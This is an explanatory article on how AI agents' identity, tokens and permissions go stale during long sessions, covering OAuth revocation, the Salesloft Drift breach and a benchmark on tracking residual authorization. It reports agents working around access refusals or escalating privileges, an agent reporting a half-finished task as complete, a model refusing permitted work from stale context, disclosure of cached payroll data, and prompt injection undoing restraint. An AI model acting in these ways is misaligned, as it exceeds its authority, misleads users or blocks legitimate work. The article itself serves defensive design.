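# Stale identity and revoked permissions in long-running agent sessions

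## How an agent's record of identity goes out of date

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to query a database, send an email, change a customer record or start another agent. Inside a company, it usually works on behalf of a particular employee, and the systems it uses have to check whether that employee, and therefore the agent, may do each thing it attempts. Security engineers divide this check into authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether that party may do what the request describes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the two separately because one can fail without the other, as when an agent holds a valid token but lacks authority for its request.

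Most identity and permission systems are designed for a person who logs in, works for a few hours and logs out, but an agent may run overnight or for several days. In that time, employees change teams, managers cut spending limits and contracts end, while the agent keeps using the identity and permissions its program received at the start. Revocation, which means withdrawing a permission, credential or account before it expires, then reaches different parts of the system at different times and never reaches some of them.

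### Where permission is written down

A company keeps its user accounts in an identity provider, the service that authenticates users and records their roles. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "finance administrator", and anyone with the role has all of them. An administrator or the human resources system creates and updates this record. Nothing else in the system reflects the organisation's intentions more closely, but the record can be late or incomplete. A manager can decide on a transfer on Monday that nobody enters until Thursday, and many applications keep their own lists of who may do what, which someone has to correct separately.

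The agent's program holds a credential, usually an access token. This is a string that the program presents with each request, and it is valid for minutes or hours. The identity provider typically issues it when the user logs in and agrees to let the agent act. That agreement is a delegation, in which one party passes some or all of its permission to another. The token carries scopes, short labels for the kinds of operation it covers, such as files.read. Scopes are coarse; as Surapani and colleagues point out, files.read does not encode which documents the task needs, who may receive them or when the task is over.

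Many access tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the user's identity, the scopes and an expiry time into the token and signs it, so any service can verify it quickly without contacting the issuer. But when an administrator edits a role, tokens already issued don't change. The program can get an updated token, typically by using a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens without the user present. Alternatively, the receiving service can use token introspection, in which it sends the token to the issuer to check whether it is still active and what it covers. Introspection only helps if the issuer connects the role change to the token. If the issuer checks only whether the token has been cancelled, it will keep reporting the token as active.

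The way a role change takes effect can vary even within one product, such as the search and monitoring software sold by Elastic. According to Elastic's *Workflow authorization*, a workflow stores a reference to an account, obtains a short-lived credential when a run starts and renews it as needed. An edit to the account's role takes effect the next time the software obtains a credential. Elastic's automated rules run on API keys, which are secret strings that a program presents in place of a login. According to Elastic's *Rule, action policy, and workflow authorization*, each type of key records its owner's access differently, so the same role change can affect two rules differently.

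The model's context, the text it works from at every step, can also hold an outdated role. When a session starts, the platform often writes a line such as "role: finance administrator" into this context. This identity metadata is ordinary text, with no expiry time and no protocol to renew it. It changes only if software adds a correction or rewrites it, and even then the old role may survive in a summary the agent made of its earlier work. The line grants no permissions, but it influences which tools the model calls and which requests it turns down. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that information picked up during a task can influence an agent's decisions without carrying any authority.

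When an agent requests an action, a backend check decides outside the model whether to allow it. The result depends heavily on which record the check reads. A service that verifies a signed token reads the credential, while a service that looks the user up at the identity provider reads the organisation's record. A sensible check ignores the model's context. Surapani and colleagues argue for this approach, in which the model proposes an action and the system treats the proposal as an input to the decision.

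### One session, hour by hour

In a hypothetical session, an agent starts at 09:00 with "role: finance administrator" in its context and an access token valid for 60 minutes. At 11:00 the company moves its user from finance to procurement. At 15:00 the company disables the user's account, but the agent keeps running until the next morning.

How the program renews the credential determines what it permits during the day. Suppose the program fetches a new token five minutes before each expiry, and the identity provider writes the user's current role into every new token. Renewals then fall at 09:55, 10:50, 11:45 and so on. Some deployments let a renewal narrow the original grant but never widen it. In those deployments, the 11:45 token would carry neither team's permissions. In the table, "believes" refers to the role implied by the text in the model's context.

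| Time | What the model believes | What the credential permits | What the organisation intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, start | User is a finance administrator | Finance operations | Finance operations |
| 11:00, transfer | User is a finance administrator | Finance operations | Procurement operations |
| 11:45, renewal | User is a finance administrator | Procurement operations | Procurement operations |
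| 15:00, account disabled | User is a finance administrator | Procurement operations, until 15:30 | Nothing |
| 15:30, last token expires | User is a finance administrator | Nothing | Nothing |
| 09:00 next day | User is a finance administrator | Nothing | Nothing |

The credential is out of date twice, for 45 minutes after the transfer and for 30 minutes after the account closes. Each period is a revocation window, meaning the time (or number of actions) between a revocation and the moment every enforcing system honours it. If an issuer creates a self-contained token at time *i* with lifetime *L*, and the revocation comes at time *r*, the window can last up to *i* + *L* − *r*. The token in use at 15:00 was created at 14:30, so it has 30 minutes left. The program tries to renew it at 15:25 and the identity provider refuses, but the old token works for five more minutes. The window that opens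 at 11:00 closes a little early because a successful renewal replaces the old token before it expires.

The model's belief is out of date for 22 hours, from the transfer until the session ends, and would stay out of date for a week if the session lasted a week, because nothing in the set-up updates the line of text that describes the user's job. Disabling the user's account does not stop a running process, so from 15:30 onward the agent has no working credential but still has a morning's worth of financial records and the outdated job description in its context. If the program also holds its own API key, with no link to the user's account, the agent would still have a working credential, and the bottom rows of the credential column should not read "nothing".

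### Four mismatches

At 11:20 the agent changes a supplier's bank details. The finance system verifies the token from 10:50, finds the finance role in it and accepts the request, although the company withdrew that permission at 11:00. No attacker is involved, and the log shows a properly authorized request. The agent's speed makes this worse than it would be for a person. An employee who has just changed jobs might open the old system once or twice out of habit, but an agent that sends a request every ten seconds gets 270 of them through between 11:00 and 11:45.

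At noon the same request fails. The token now identifies the person as working in procurement, while the context still describes a finance administrator, so the backend refuses an action that appears allowed from the context. The refusal is correct access control, but it may stop a batch of a hundred payments after the fortieth. The agent could also easily mistake it for a technical fault and work around it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials to escalate its privileges. Elastic prevents one such workaround by making the run fail, rather than fall back to a user's permissions, if the account is gone or lacks a privilege.

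Suppose that at 14:00 the user, who now works in procurement, asks the agent to approve a purchase order. The company and the token both now allow this, but the model declines because its context still describes a finance administrator, and finance administrators do not approve purchase orders. The model calls no tool, so no backend check runs and no denied request appears in a log. This is probably the least dangerous of the mismatches and also the hardest to count, since the only trace is the refusal in the conversation.

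The remaining case involves no tool call. At 10:30 the agent loaded a payroll file for a legitimate task. At 13:00 the user, now in procurement, asks what a former colleague earns, and the model answers from its context. No backend checks the request, so neither a shorter-lived token nor introspection would have prevented the disclosure. Zhou and Zhang observe that a cached result can remain available after access to its source is lost. They also note that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on, so the answer might have needed its own check even before the transfer. A commenter from the security company Atsign made a similar point under the NIST post, that revocation has to reach data already delivered and that most designs skip this. The commenter was advertising a product that supposedly does it, but the criticism of other designs fits the timeline reasonably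 well.

Is the list complete? For any single request, the model, the credential and the organisation can each be for or against, which makes eight combinations, and in two of them all three agree. Of the other six:

- The model and the credential are for, the organisation against: the withdrawn action succeeds.
- The model is for and the credential against: the backend refuses. This covers two combinations, because the organisation may be against the action too, or may be for it and have let the token lapse.
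- The model is against and the organisation for: the model turns down permitted work, whatever the credential allows. This covers two more.
- The credential alone is for: nothing goes wrong, but only the model's restraint prevents it.

The last combination would arise at 11:20 if someone had told the model about the transfer but nobody had changed the token. The model's restraint would be a poor safeguard, even though this combination looks harmless. Surapani and colleagues work on the assumption that language models are "unreliable authorization subjects", and a malicious instruction hidden in an email that the agent reads could undo the restraint. The count excludes disclosure from context because it involves no request to allow or refuse.

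### Time of check and time of use

The fault behind the 11:20 request is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error, in which a system checks a condition and relies on the result after the condition has changed. In the textbook example from operating systems, a program checks that a user may open a file, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the substitute. The gap between check and use usually lasts a fraction of a second, and exploiting it takes some skill. In the timeline, the identity provider checked the user's role at 10:50 and the finance system relied on the result at 11:20. An ordinary personnel change can easily happen within that half hour, so the error can occur without an attacker.

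Researchers have begun to measure this class of error in agents, though mostly for things other than permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the security literature on coding agents, describes the typical form: an agent validates a file or web page, then acts on a stale copy after the original has changed. The survey reports that on TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark of 66 tasks, combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changed state and merged tools reduced the share of runs containing such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The benchmark doesn't measure how often permissions change during a session, which depends on the employer and the session's length. The results do suggest that the error is hard to eliminate, since three defences designed specifically for it reduced its rate by only a third.

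Practitioners encounter stale permissions when they build workflows that pause. In *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a question on the forum of the workflow software Temporal, a developer describes a "temporal validity gap" between planning an action and executing it, during which permissions or resource policies may change. The developer attributes the gap to waits for human approval and repeated retries. Human approval is a safety measure, but waiting for it lengthens the gap. If a manager takes three hours to approve a request, the preceding permission check is three hours older when the action runs.

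### What official and community guidance says

OWASP, a community project known for its ranked lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. The list covers permissions that change mid-workflow under ASI03, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", although none of the ten headings mentions them and OWASP's announcement illustrates ASI03 with leaked credentials. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, lists time-of-check to time-of-use among its common patterns. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recounts OWASP's own example, "Workflow Authorization Drift", in which a procurement agent obtains authorization for a purchase, someone then reduces the user's spending limit, and the purchase still goes through on the earlier token. This is the same problem as the 11:20 request, except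 that a spending limit changes instead of a role.

OWASP recommends authorizing each action afresh and tying permissions to a task and a time limit. This is sound advice, but each new decision has to use the organisation's record, or something recently derived from it. A finance system that verifies the same signed token 270 times has, in a sense, authorized each action afresh, but none of those checks would reveal the transfer.

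In its August post, NIST criticises static API keys and long-lived tokens, mainly because anyone who obtains one can use it, and notes that people deploy short-lived agents without equally short-lived credentials. The post covers credentials that outlive the agent but does not discuss the case in the timeline, where the agent outlives its user's role. A reader raised that case in the comments, writing that most of the remaining practical work lies between "authorized at the start and still authorized as execution changes". NIST had already raised related questions in February. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asked the public whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or ephemeral and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys.

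*AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats the problem mainly as one of duration. It defines authorization drift as the gap between when something should lose access and when it does, and cites an OWASP figure that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after anyone needs them. That figure covers credentials in general, not agent sessions in particular. In the article's own, more relevant example, an agent's task ends on day 10, the employee leaves on day 30, and the token is valid for 90 days, so the credential still works 80 days after the task and 60 days after the departure. Both periods are far longer than the 45 minutes in the timeline.

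Surapani and colleagues use a broader term, authority drift, for cases where the permission an agent can exercise at a tool is wider, harder to trace back to a person or looser in time than what the user delegated when the task began. They include temporal decay, in which an authorization goes out of date as the work proceeds, alongside faults such as careless delegation between agents. Temporal decay fits this definition a little awkwardly, because the definition compares the agent's permission with the original grant. At 11:20 the agent does exactly what its user delegated at 09:00, but the grant itself is no longer valid, so a monitor that held the agent strictly to that grant would let the request through. Their proposed design handles this case better than the definition does, because it makes the decision at each tool call and takes the temporal context into account. They also list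 events that should trigger revocation for an agent, including the end of the task, the removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, and signs of an injected instruction. These events have no equivalent when a person leaves a job, and they can make an agent's permission stale even when nothing has changed for its user.

Nearly all of this guidance is about requests. If a company followed it perfectly, the bank details would stay as they were at 11:20, and the agent would be refused 25 minutes sooner but still have the same half-finished batch to deal with. The purchase order at 14:00 would still go unapproved, and the question about the colleague's salary would still be answered.

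## Access tokens that expire too soon or last too long

Agents commonly get their access tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account at another service without sharing their password. After the user approves the access once, the token's issuer, often part of the identity provider, sends the agent's program an access token and usually a refresh token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the specification for presenting these tokens to a service, recommend that issuers make access tokens last an hour or less to limit the damage from theft.

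A one-hour lifetime works badly for agents' access tokens. Many tasks take longer than that, so the token expires while the user still wants the work done. But if permission is revoked, the token can remain valid for up to an hour, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot that nobody wants any more.

### Step 27 of 40

tianpan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task*, a post on a software engineering blog, describes a typical failure: an agent has been working on a 40-step task, and at step 27 a service refuses its call. Even a one-hour token and a forty-minute task can produce this. If the token is already 34 minutes old when the task starts, and each step takes a minute, the token runs out after step 26.

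Recovery should be routine. The program sends the request for step 27, and the service returns HTTP status 401 with the error code `invalid_token` because the token has expired. The program then sends its refresh token to the issuer, receives a new access token and repeats the call. Jones and Hardt explicitly allow this, and it doesn't have to involve the model.

According to the post, recovery fails because no single layer of the software is responsible for the credential. The code that can refresh a token sits in a networking library, but the wrapper that connects the model to the tool doesn't use it. When the token is refused, the model therefore receives a failed tool call. It tries something else, perhaps a call that needs no login and appears to succeed, or it concludes that the task is complete enough. The user then gets a success message for a half-finished task. The post is a practitioner's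 description and gives no incident counts, but each step it describes is ordinary.

Undoing the work can also fail. CLI Agent Spec's *Credential Expiry Mid-Session*, part of a set of design rules for command-line tools that agents use, points out that an agent may attempt a rollback with the same expired credential. The first 26 steps then stay in place, even if they don't make sense without the other 14.

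The blog recommends renewing the token both before it expires and after a refusal. The program should renew the token once it has used 70–80% of its lifetime, which in this example falls between 8 and 14 minutes into the task, well before step 27. Renewing after a refusal covers clocks that disagree and tokens that someone cancelled early. In that case the program should renew and retry only once, because repeated attempts overload the issuer and hide genuine refusals.

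### Two calls, one refresh token

Agents often run several tool calls in parallel, and a routine token renewal can then cut off all their access. This can happen when the issuer uses refresh token rotation, which protects against theft by replacing the refresh token every time a program uses it. For example, steps 27 and 28 might run at the same time, both get a 401, and both read the same refresh token, R1, from storage.

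1. Step 27 sends R1. The issuer returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2, and invalidates R1.
2. Step 28 sends R1 a few milliseconds later.
3. The issuer sees an invalidated refresh token, exactly as it would if a thief had copied R1. It cannot tell the thief from the legitimate program, so it revokes R2.
4. The agent may have a working access token for a while, but it has no way to get another.

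The revocation in step 3 is deliberate. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, accepts in its *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that the legitimate program will have to get the user's approval again. On a website the user only has to log in again, but an agent running overnight has to wait until someone is awake to approve it.

The usual remedy is a lock that lets only one call refresh at a time. A call that gets the lock must first reread the stored token, or step 28 would wait its turn and still send R1. An agent running on several machines needs a lock they all share. Even a correct lock doesn't help if the issuer replaces R1 and the network drops the reply, because the program then has only R1, and sending it again looks like theft to the issuer.

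tianpan.co treats rotation as close to universal, but the IETF requirement is narrower. It applies to programs that cannot keep a secret, such as an application on a user's laptop, and it gives issuers a choice between rotating refresh tokens and binding each one cryptographically to a single installation of the program. With binding and no rotation, parallel calls can safely use the same refresh token. Whether an agent is exposed to this race therefore depends on its provider, and a team should find out before it lets the agent run calls in parallel.

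### What "unauthorized" can mean

An agent should refresh its token if it has expired, stop if the token has been revoked, and ask someone if it never had the permission it needs. The standard error codes only partly distinguish these cases.

| What happened | Response in the standard | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The token expired | 401, `invalid_token` | Refresh and retry once |
| Someone revoked the token | 401, `invalid_token` | Stop, once the issuer refuses a refresh |
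| The token doesn't cover the operation | 403, `insufficient_scope`, sometimes with the scope needed | Ask the user or an administrator |
| The request carried no token | 401, no error code | Report a fault in the program |

A service returns the same status and error code whether a token is expired, revoked or malformed. The response can include an `error_description`, which Jones and Hardt set to "The access token expired" in one example. But this field is free text meant for developers, and a service may leave it out.

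Sometimes the service, like the agent, doesn't know why a token is inactive. When a service looks up an inactive token, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) advises the issuer to reply only that it is inactive, leaving out the reason to avoid disclosing too much to a third party. This is sensible for the issuer, but it withholds information an agent needs to decide whether to carry on.

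Many tools return even less information than the standard provides for. In an example from CLI Agent Spec, an agent starts a deployment with a credential valid for 15 minutes. When it checks on the job 16 minutes later, it gets "Access denied". That message could mean that the credential has expired, that the agent lacks permission to view jobs, or that the job doesn't exist. An agent that guesses wrong either retries a request that will always be refused or abandons a task it could have continued by refreshing the credential once.

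The specification proposes separate codes for expired credentials and denied permission. It also includes the expiry time, a flag for whether retrying makes sense, and the command that renews the credential. This would clear up the deployment example, but the proposal has no separate code for revocation, the case in which persistence does the most harm. The renewal command is also a security risk because the sample code runs whatever command the error message contains, and a compromised tool could insert a malicious one. A safer program would keep its own list of renewal commands and ignore the one in the message.

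For tools that don't make the distinction, the specification recommends treating every 401 and 403 as final. For a 401, tianpan.co's rule of one refresh and one retry seems better. The issuer decides whether the refresh succeeds, so the attempt can't restore access that the issuer has recorded as revoked. If the issuer refuses, typically with the code `invalid_grant`, the program has a much clearer reason to stop than the original 401. The program can also check the token's stated expiry, because a 401 forty minutes before that time is unlikely to be ordinary expiry.

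After a role change, a token may still cover an operation that the user's new role doesn't allow. The service will probably return a 403, and an agent that mistakes this for a missing scope may ask the user to approve wider access. The call will fail even if the user approves, because they can't delegate a permission they no longer have. The agent should instead ask an administrator, or ask whether the task still belongs to this user.

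### What a refresh checks again

At each refresh, the issuer checks that the refresh token is valid and belongs to the program presenting it. The IETF guidance requires the issuer to tie the refresh token to the scopes and services the user approved, so an agent cannot gain wider access by refreshing. These checks do not cover the user's current job.

The guidance allows issuers to revoke refresh tokens automatically after a password change or logout, but does not require it. It also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity. This helps with forgotten applications, but not with a busy agent, which refreshes its access token every hour and so never counts as inactive.

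OAuth's designers had reasons for separating access from the login session. In *JWT access tokens and the revocation endpoint*, an October 2020 discussion on the OAuth working group's mailing list, one participant gives the example of a user who lets LinkedIn post to Twitter. The posts should keep appearing after the user logs out of the session in which they gave permission. The participant adds that developers could tie a token's life to the login session, but the standards did not define how. Most people would want this separation for sharing posts, but it's a worse fit for an employee's agent. In tianpan.co's example, a user starts an agent at 9:00 and the company removes the user at 9:30. At 9:45 the refresh token still works, and the log attributes every action to someone who has left.

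Whether a refreshed token reflects a role change depends on the issuer. In the finance-to-procurement timeline, the agent's finance access ended at 11:45 because the issuer wrote the user's current role into the new token. An issuer that copies the role from the original approval would have produced another finance token at 11:45, and another at 12:40. Shorter lifetimes would not have helped, since each new token would still carry the old role. The blog's solution is to refresh a token only if the user is still entitled to the access, and otherwise to pause the task and call in a person.

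Refreshing an access token doesn't update the model's context. As Richer notes, OAuth treats a token's contents as opaque to the program that carries it, so the program isn't expected to read the user's new role from the new token. The response that delivers the token includes its lifetime and sometimes a list of scopes, but not the user's role.

### What revocation promises

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to tell the issuer that it no longer needs a token. Issuers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If an issuer can't revoke access tokens, those already in use remain valid after the refresh token is revoked. The standard describes invalidation as immediate but allows for a delay during which only some servers have been notified of it.

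How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. If a service checks the token with the issuer on every request, the revocation takes effect at the next request. Services often store the issuer's answer for a while to save time. "OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection" (Richer) permits this, though the stored answer may be out of date. A service that stores answers for 60 seconds can accept a token for up to 60 seconds after it is revoked.

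A service that checks the signature locally will accept a revoked token until it expires, because revocation doesn't alter the signature. Rejecting it sooner requires additional communication between the issuer and the service, which the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues doesn't cover. In *Am I revoking my access tokens correctly?*, a question on the forum of the identity company Okta, a developer finds that a revoked token still opens protected parts of an application. The reply attributes this to local checking and suggests either looking tokens up or limiting their lifetime to five minutes.

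A success response from the issuer is weak evidence that an agent has lost access, because the issuer returns status 200 both when it revokes a token and when the token was already invalid. According to Curity, which makes software for issuing tokens, revoking a refresh token that rotation has already replaced has no effect. An administrator who finds yesterday's refresh token in a log and revokes it could therefore get a success code while the agent keeps using today's. Revoking an access token in Curity's system cancels only that token, so the agent could fetch another. To end the whole delegation, the administrator has to revoke the refresh token currently in use.

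*A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) describes a more reliable test from an essay by Michał Piszczek. The tester revokes a credential and keeps sending requests with it through every region and service until each one rejects it. The result that matters is the time until the last rejection, because an average would hide a single service, such as payments, that was still accepting requests. Piszczek suggests repeating the test with parts of the system switched off or delayed.

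Under the 2013 standard, the program that holds a token requests its revocation, so an employer's security team can't use the standard to cancel tokens held by an outside agent platform. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard from February, would let an identity provider or a security tool ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. Services that check signatures locally would still need some way to learn of the revocation, such as a pushed notice.

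### How long a token should live

Short-lived tokens limit the damage without requiring an extra connection between issuer and service. The issuer only has to refuse the next refresh and let the old token expire.

Suppose that services check tokens locally, the issuer refuses every refresh after a revocation, and the revocation arrives at a random moment. If the program renews each token exactly when its lifetime *L* ends, the token in use at that moment is equally likely to have any amount of time left between zero and *L*. The revocation window is then at most *L* and on average *L*/2.

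Early renewal raises the average time left on a token. A program that renews after a fraction *f* of the lifetime *L* never uses a token older than *fL*, so the time left is always between (1 − *f*)*L* and *L* and averages (1 − *f*/2)*L*. The table uses *f* = 0.75, the middle of the range tianpan.co recommends.

| Token lifetime | Worst case | Average, renewing at expiry | Average, renewing at 75% | Renewals per day at 75% |
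|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 384 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 128 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 32 |

Renewing tokens early, which prevents the failure at step 27, therefore lengthens the average window by a quarter when a company disables an account. It shortens the window after a role change, provided the issuer writes the new role into the next token. The agent then stops using its old role at the next renewal, which for a one-hour token comes after 22.5 minutes on average and 45 at most. However, the old token remains valid until it expires, so anyone who kept a copy could still use the old role.

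A token's lifetime is only a rough measure of the harm it allows, because a faster agent can do more in the same time. At 100 actions a second, a rate Lane reports from Piszczek's essay, an agent can take 90,000 actions before a 15-minute token expires.

Shorter lifetimes put more load on the issuer. A thousand agents with five-minute tokens would make 384,000 renewals a day, against 32,000 with one-hour tokens. Even the higher figure is far below the load from looking up every request, which would take 8.64 million lookups a day if each agent sent a request every ten seconds.

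Dependence on the issuer is probably the more serious drawback. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token loses access before it comes back. With 15-minute tokens renewed at 75% of their lifetime, a little over half do. With one-hour tokens renewed at the same point, no agent loses access, because every token has at least 15 minutes left when the outage begins. More frequent renewals also create more chances for two parallel calls to collide. A five-minute lifetime seems worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but hard to justify for one that reads a public calendar.

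All of these figures hold only if the issuer refuses the refresh. If it doesn't, the window lasts as long as the delegation, which could be months, and the lifetime of the access token hardly matters.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 showed how much access a long-lived delegation can give. Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites. Many of those companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

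According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole the tokens. Salesforce accepted the tokens because the delegations behind them were still in force. No employee had changed roles and no customer had withdrawn permission, so the breach is evidence about long-lived delegation rather than role changes during a session.

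Attackers used the tokens against Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report by investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce ended that access by revoking every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. Customers then had to approve the connection again. Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

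One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential on 12 August and returned several times over the next few days to study the data. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of the company's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after the revocation.

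Shorter-lived access tokens probably would not have prevented this. The export would have finished within the lifetime of a five-minute token, and a thief who can use a refresh token can obtain new access tokens for as long as the issuer accepts it. Binding tokens to a cryptographic key makes a copied token useless on its own, but as Lane explains, the protection fails if the attacker also obtains the key or can run code where the program uses it. An attacker already inside Drift's cloud environment might have been able to do either. Limiting the lifetime of the delegation itself would have helped more, but only if it expired before the attacker came back.

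The revocation on 20 August didn't cover everything Drift could reach. On 28 August investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens. Salesloft later replaced the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the remaining affected OAuth tokens, and took Drift offline on 5 September. Customers who had connected other services to Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one service at a time.

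The stolen support cases also contained credentials, because customers sometimes paste them into requests for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the exported text. Revoking Drift's tokens had not invalidated these, so Cloudflare replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

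## An experiment on whether models know what is still allowed

Anyone who withdraws a permission must work out which other permissions depended on it and which, like Cloudflare's API tokens, do not. An agent that relies on its context must do the same, using whatever it has kept of the session.

In September 2026 Choi and colleagues released ResidualAuth, a set of theorems and a benchmark on how well language models know what is still allowed after access is revoked. Their opening example has two organisations whose access lists show the same people and agents with access to the same things. Each organisation then offboards someone. In the first, this cancels an agent's data export, because the agent's permission depended on the access that the organisation has just withdrawn. In the second, the export stays valid, because the agent also holds an independent grant.

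### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

The smallest case has an owner, who always holds the permission, and two recipients, A and B. In the first organisation, the owner grants the permission to A, and A grants it to B. In the second, the owner also grants it directly to B. In both, a recipient holds the permission only while a chain of grants leads back to the owner.

| | Owner to A, A to B | The same, plus owner to B |
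|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission now | A and B | A and B |
| After A withdraws its grant to B | A | A and B |
| After the owner withdraws A's grant instead | Nobody | B |

A somewhat richer record of who can reach whom through any chain of grants doesn't help either, because in both organisations the owner reaches A and B, and A reaches B. The extra grant doesn't change anyone's access until somebody withdraws another grant.

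Choi and colleagues therefore compare histories by their possible futures. Two histories leave the same "residual authorization state" if every later sequence of grants, withdrawals and uses would be valid after both or after neither. If nobody ever withdraws a permission, the current list determines this state, which takes *N* bits for *N* recipients, one yes or no for each. Once withdrawals are possible, the state can take about *N*² bits.

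The main theorem concerns how much the current picture can hide. For *N* recipients, at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) distinct states can agree completely on who can reach whom. The proof is short:

1. Put the recipients in a line. The owner grants the permission to the first, the first grants it to the second, and so on. Everyone now holds it, and each party reaches everyone further down the line.
2. Add any selection of shortcuts, meaning grants that skip at least one place. A shortcut connects two parties that the line already connects, so the current picture stays the same.
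3. Count the possible shortcuts. The owner and *N* recipients form *N*(*N*+1)/2 forward pairs, and the line uses *N* of them, which leaves *N*(*N*−1)/2.
4. To find out whether a particular shortcut exists, withdraw every other direct grant to its recipient and see whether the recipient can still use the permission. Any two selections of shortcuts differ on at least one such test.

With two recipients there is one possible shortcut, so there are two states, the two organisations in the table. With ten recipients there are 45 possible shortcuts and 2^45 states, about 35 trillion, all with the same access list, "all ten allowed".

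Forty-five bits fit in six bytes, so a database that stores the grants themselves can handle them easily. Errors arise when a system keeps a summary instead of the grants, as an agent often does late in a long session. Choi and colleagues give a lower bound on these errors. If *m* shortcuts are each equally likely to be present or absent, and a summary carries *b* bits of information about them, then the error rate on a randomly chosen test is at least *h*⁻¹(1 − *b*/*m*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*) and the inverse lies between 0 and ½. At least 11% of the answers will be wrong if the summary carries half the information, and half will be wrong if it carries none. Looking something up can lower this bound, but longer reasoning can't, because it adds no information about which grants existed.

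An organisation could also simplify its grants by allowing each recipient only one grantor. The grants then form a tree, which the record of who reaches whom determines completely, and the state for ten recipients takes about 32 bits instead of about 100. But this rule would forbid the second grant that kept the export valid in the opening example, so a recipient would lose access whenever its only grantor did. The organisation may want that for some permissions.

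The answer also depends on whether withdrawing a permission withdraws those derived from it, and real systems differ. In Vault, HashiCorp's software for managing secrets, revoking a token normally revokes the tokens created from it, except for "orphan" tokens, which have no parent. The OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another doesn't require a lasting link between the two. Zhou and Zhang list revocation across changing delegation graphs as one of the complications that agent workflows introduce. They also describe a case where history matters even though nothing has been revoked. Two purchasing agents may each be correctly listed as allowed to buy one item, but together exceed the limit for the task.

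### Extracts, histories and trusted answers

The benchmark turns the smallest case into a stream of events. In one example, an administrator lets a manager post to a channel and pass that permission on, and the manager grants it to an agent. The agent then receives a second grant, from the administrator in one version and from the manager again in the other. Twenty-seven events follow that change nothing. The administrator then withdraws the manager's permission, and the agent asks to post a message. The request should succeed in the first version and fail in the second.

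The two versions form a matched pair, and a model scores only if it gets both right. A model that always answered "allow" would get half the individual decisions right but no pairs, and one that decided each case by coin toss would get a quarter of the pairs on average.

In the access study, four open-weight models each faced 16 pairs with four separate permissions to track. They saw an extract of the history, which software had cut to 256 tokens by a fixed procedure. In a second condition, they could also use a tool that returned the correct decision on the current request. In a third, they had a sham tool whose replies had the same format, but software computed them from the text of the request without consulting any record of grants.

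| Model | Extract only | Extract and sham tool | Extract and trusted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Ministral 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Both versions of a pair end with the same request, so the sham tool gives the same reply to both, and a model that follows it must get one wrong. The results in the middle column therefore show that having just any tool to consult was not enough. The sham did still affect Ministral, which got only 1 of 32 individual decisions right from extracts, far worse than giving the same answer every time, but 16 of 32 with the sham. The sham seems to have led it to give usable answers without making them better informed.

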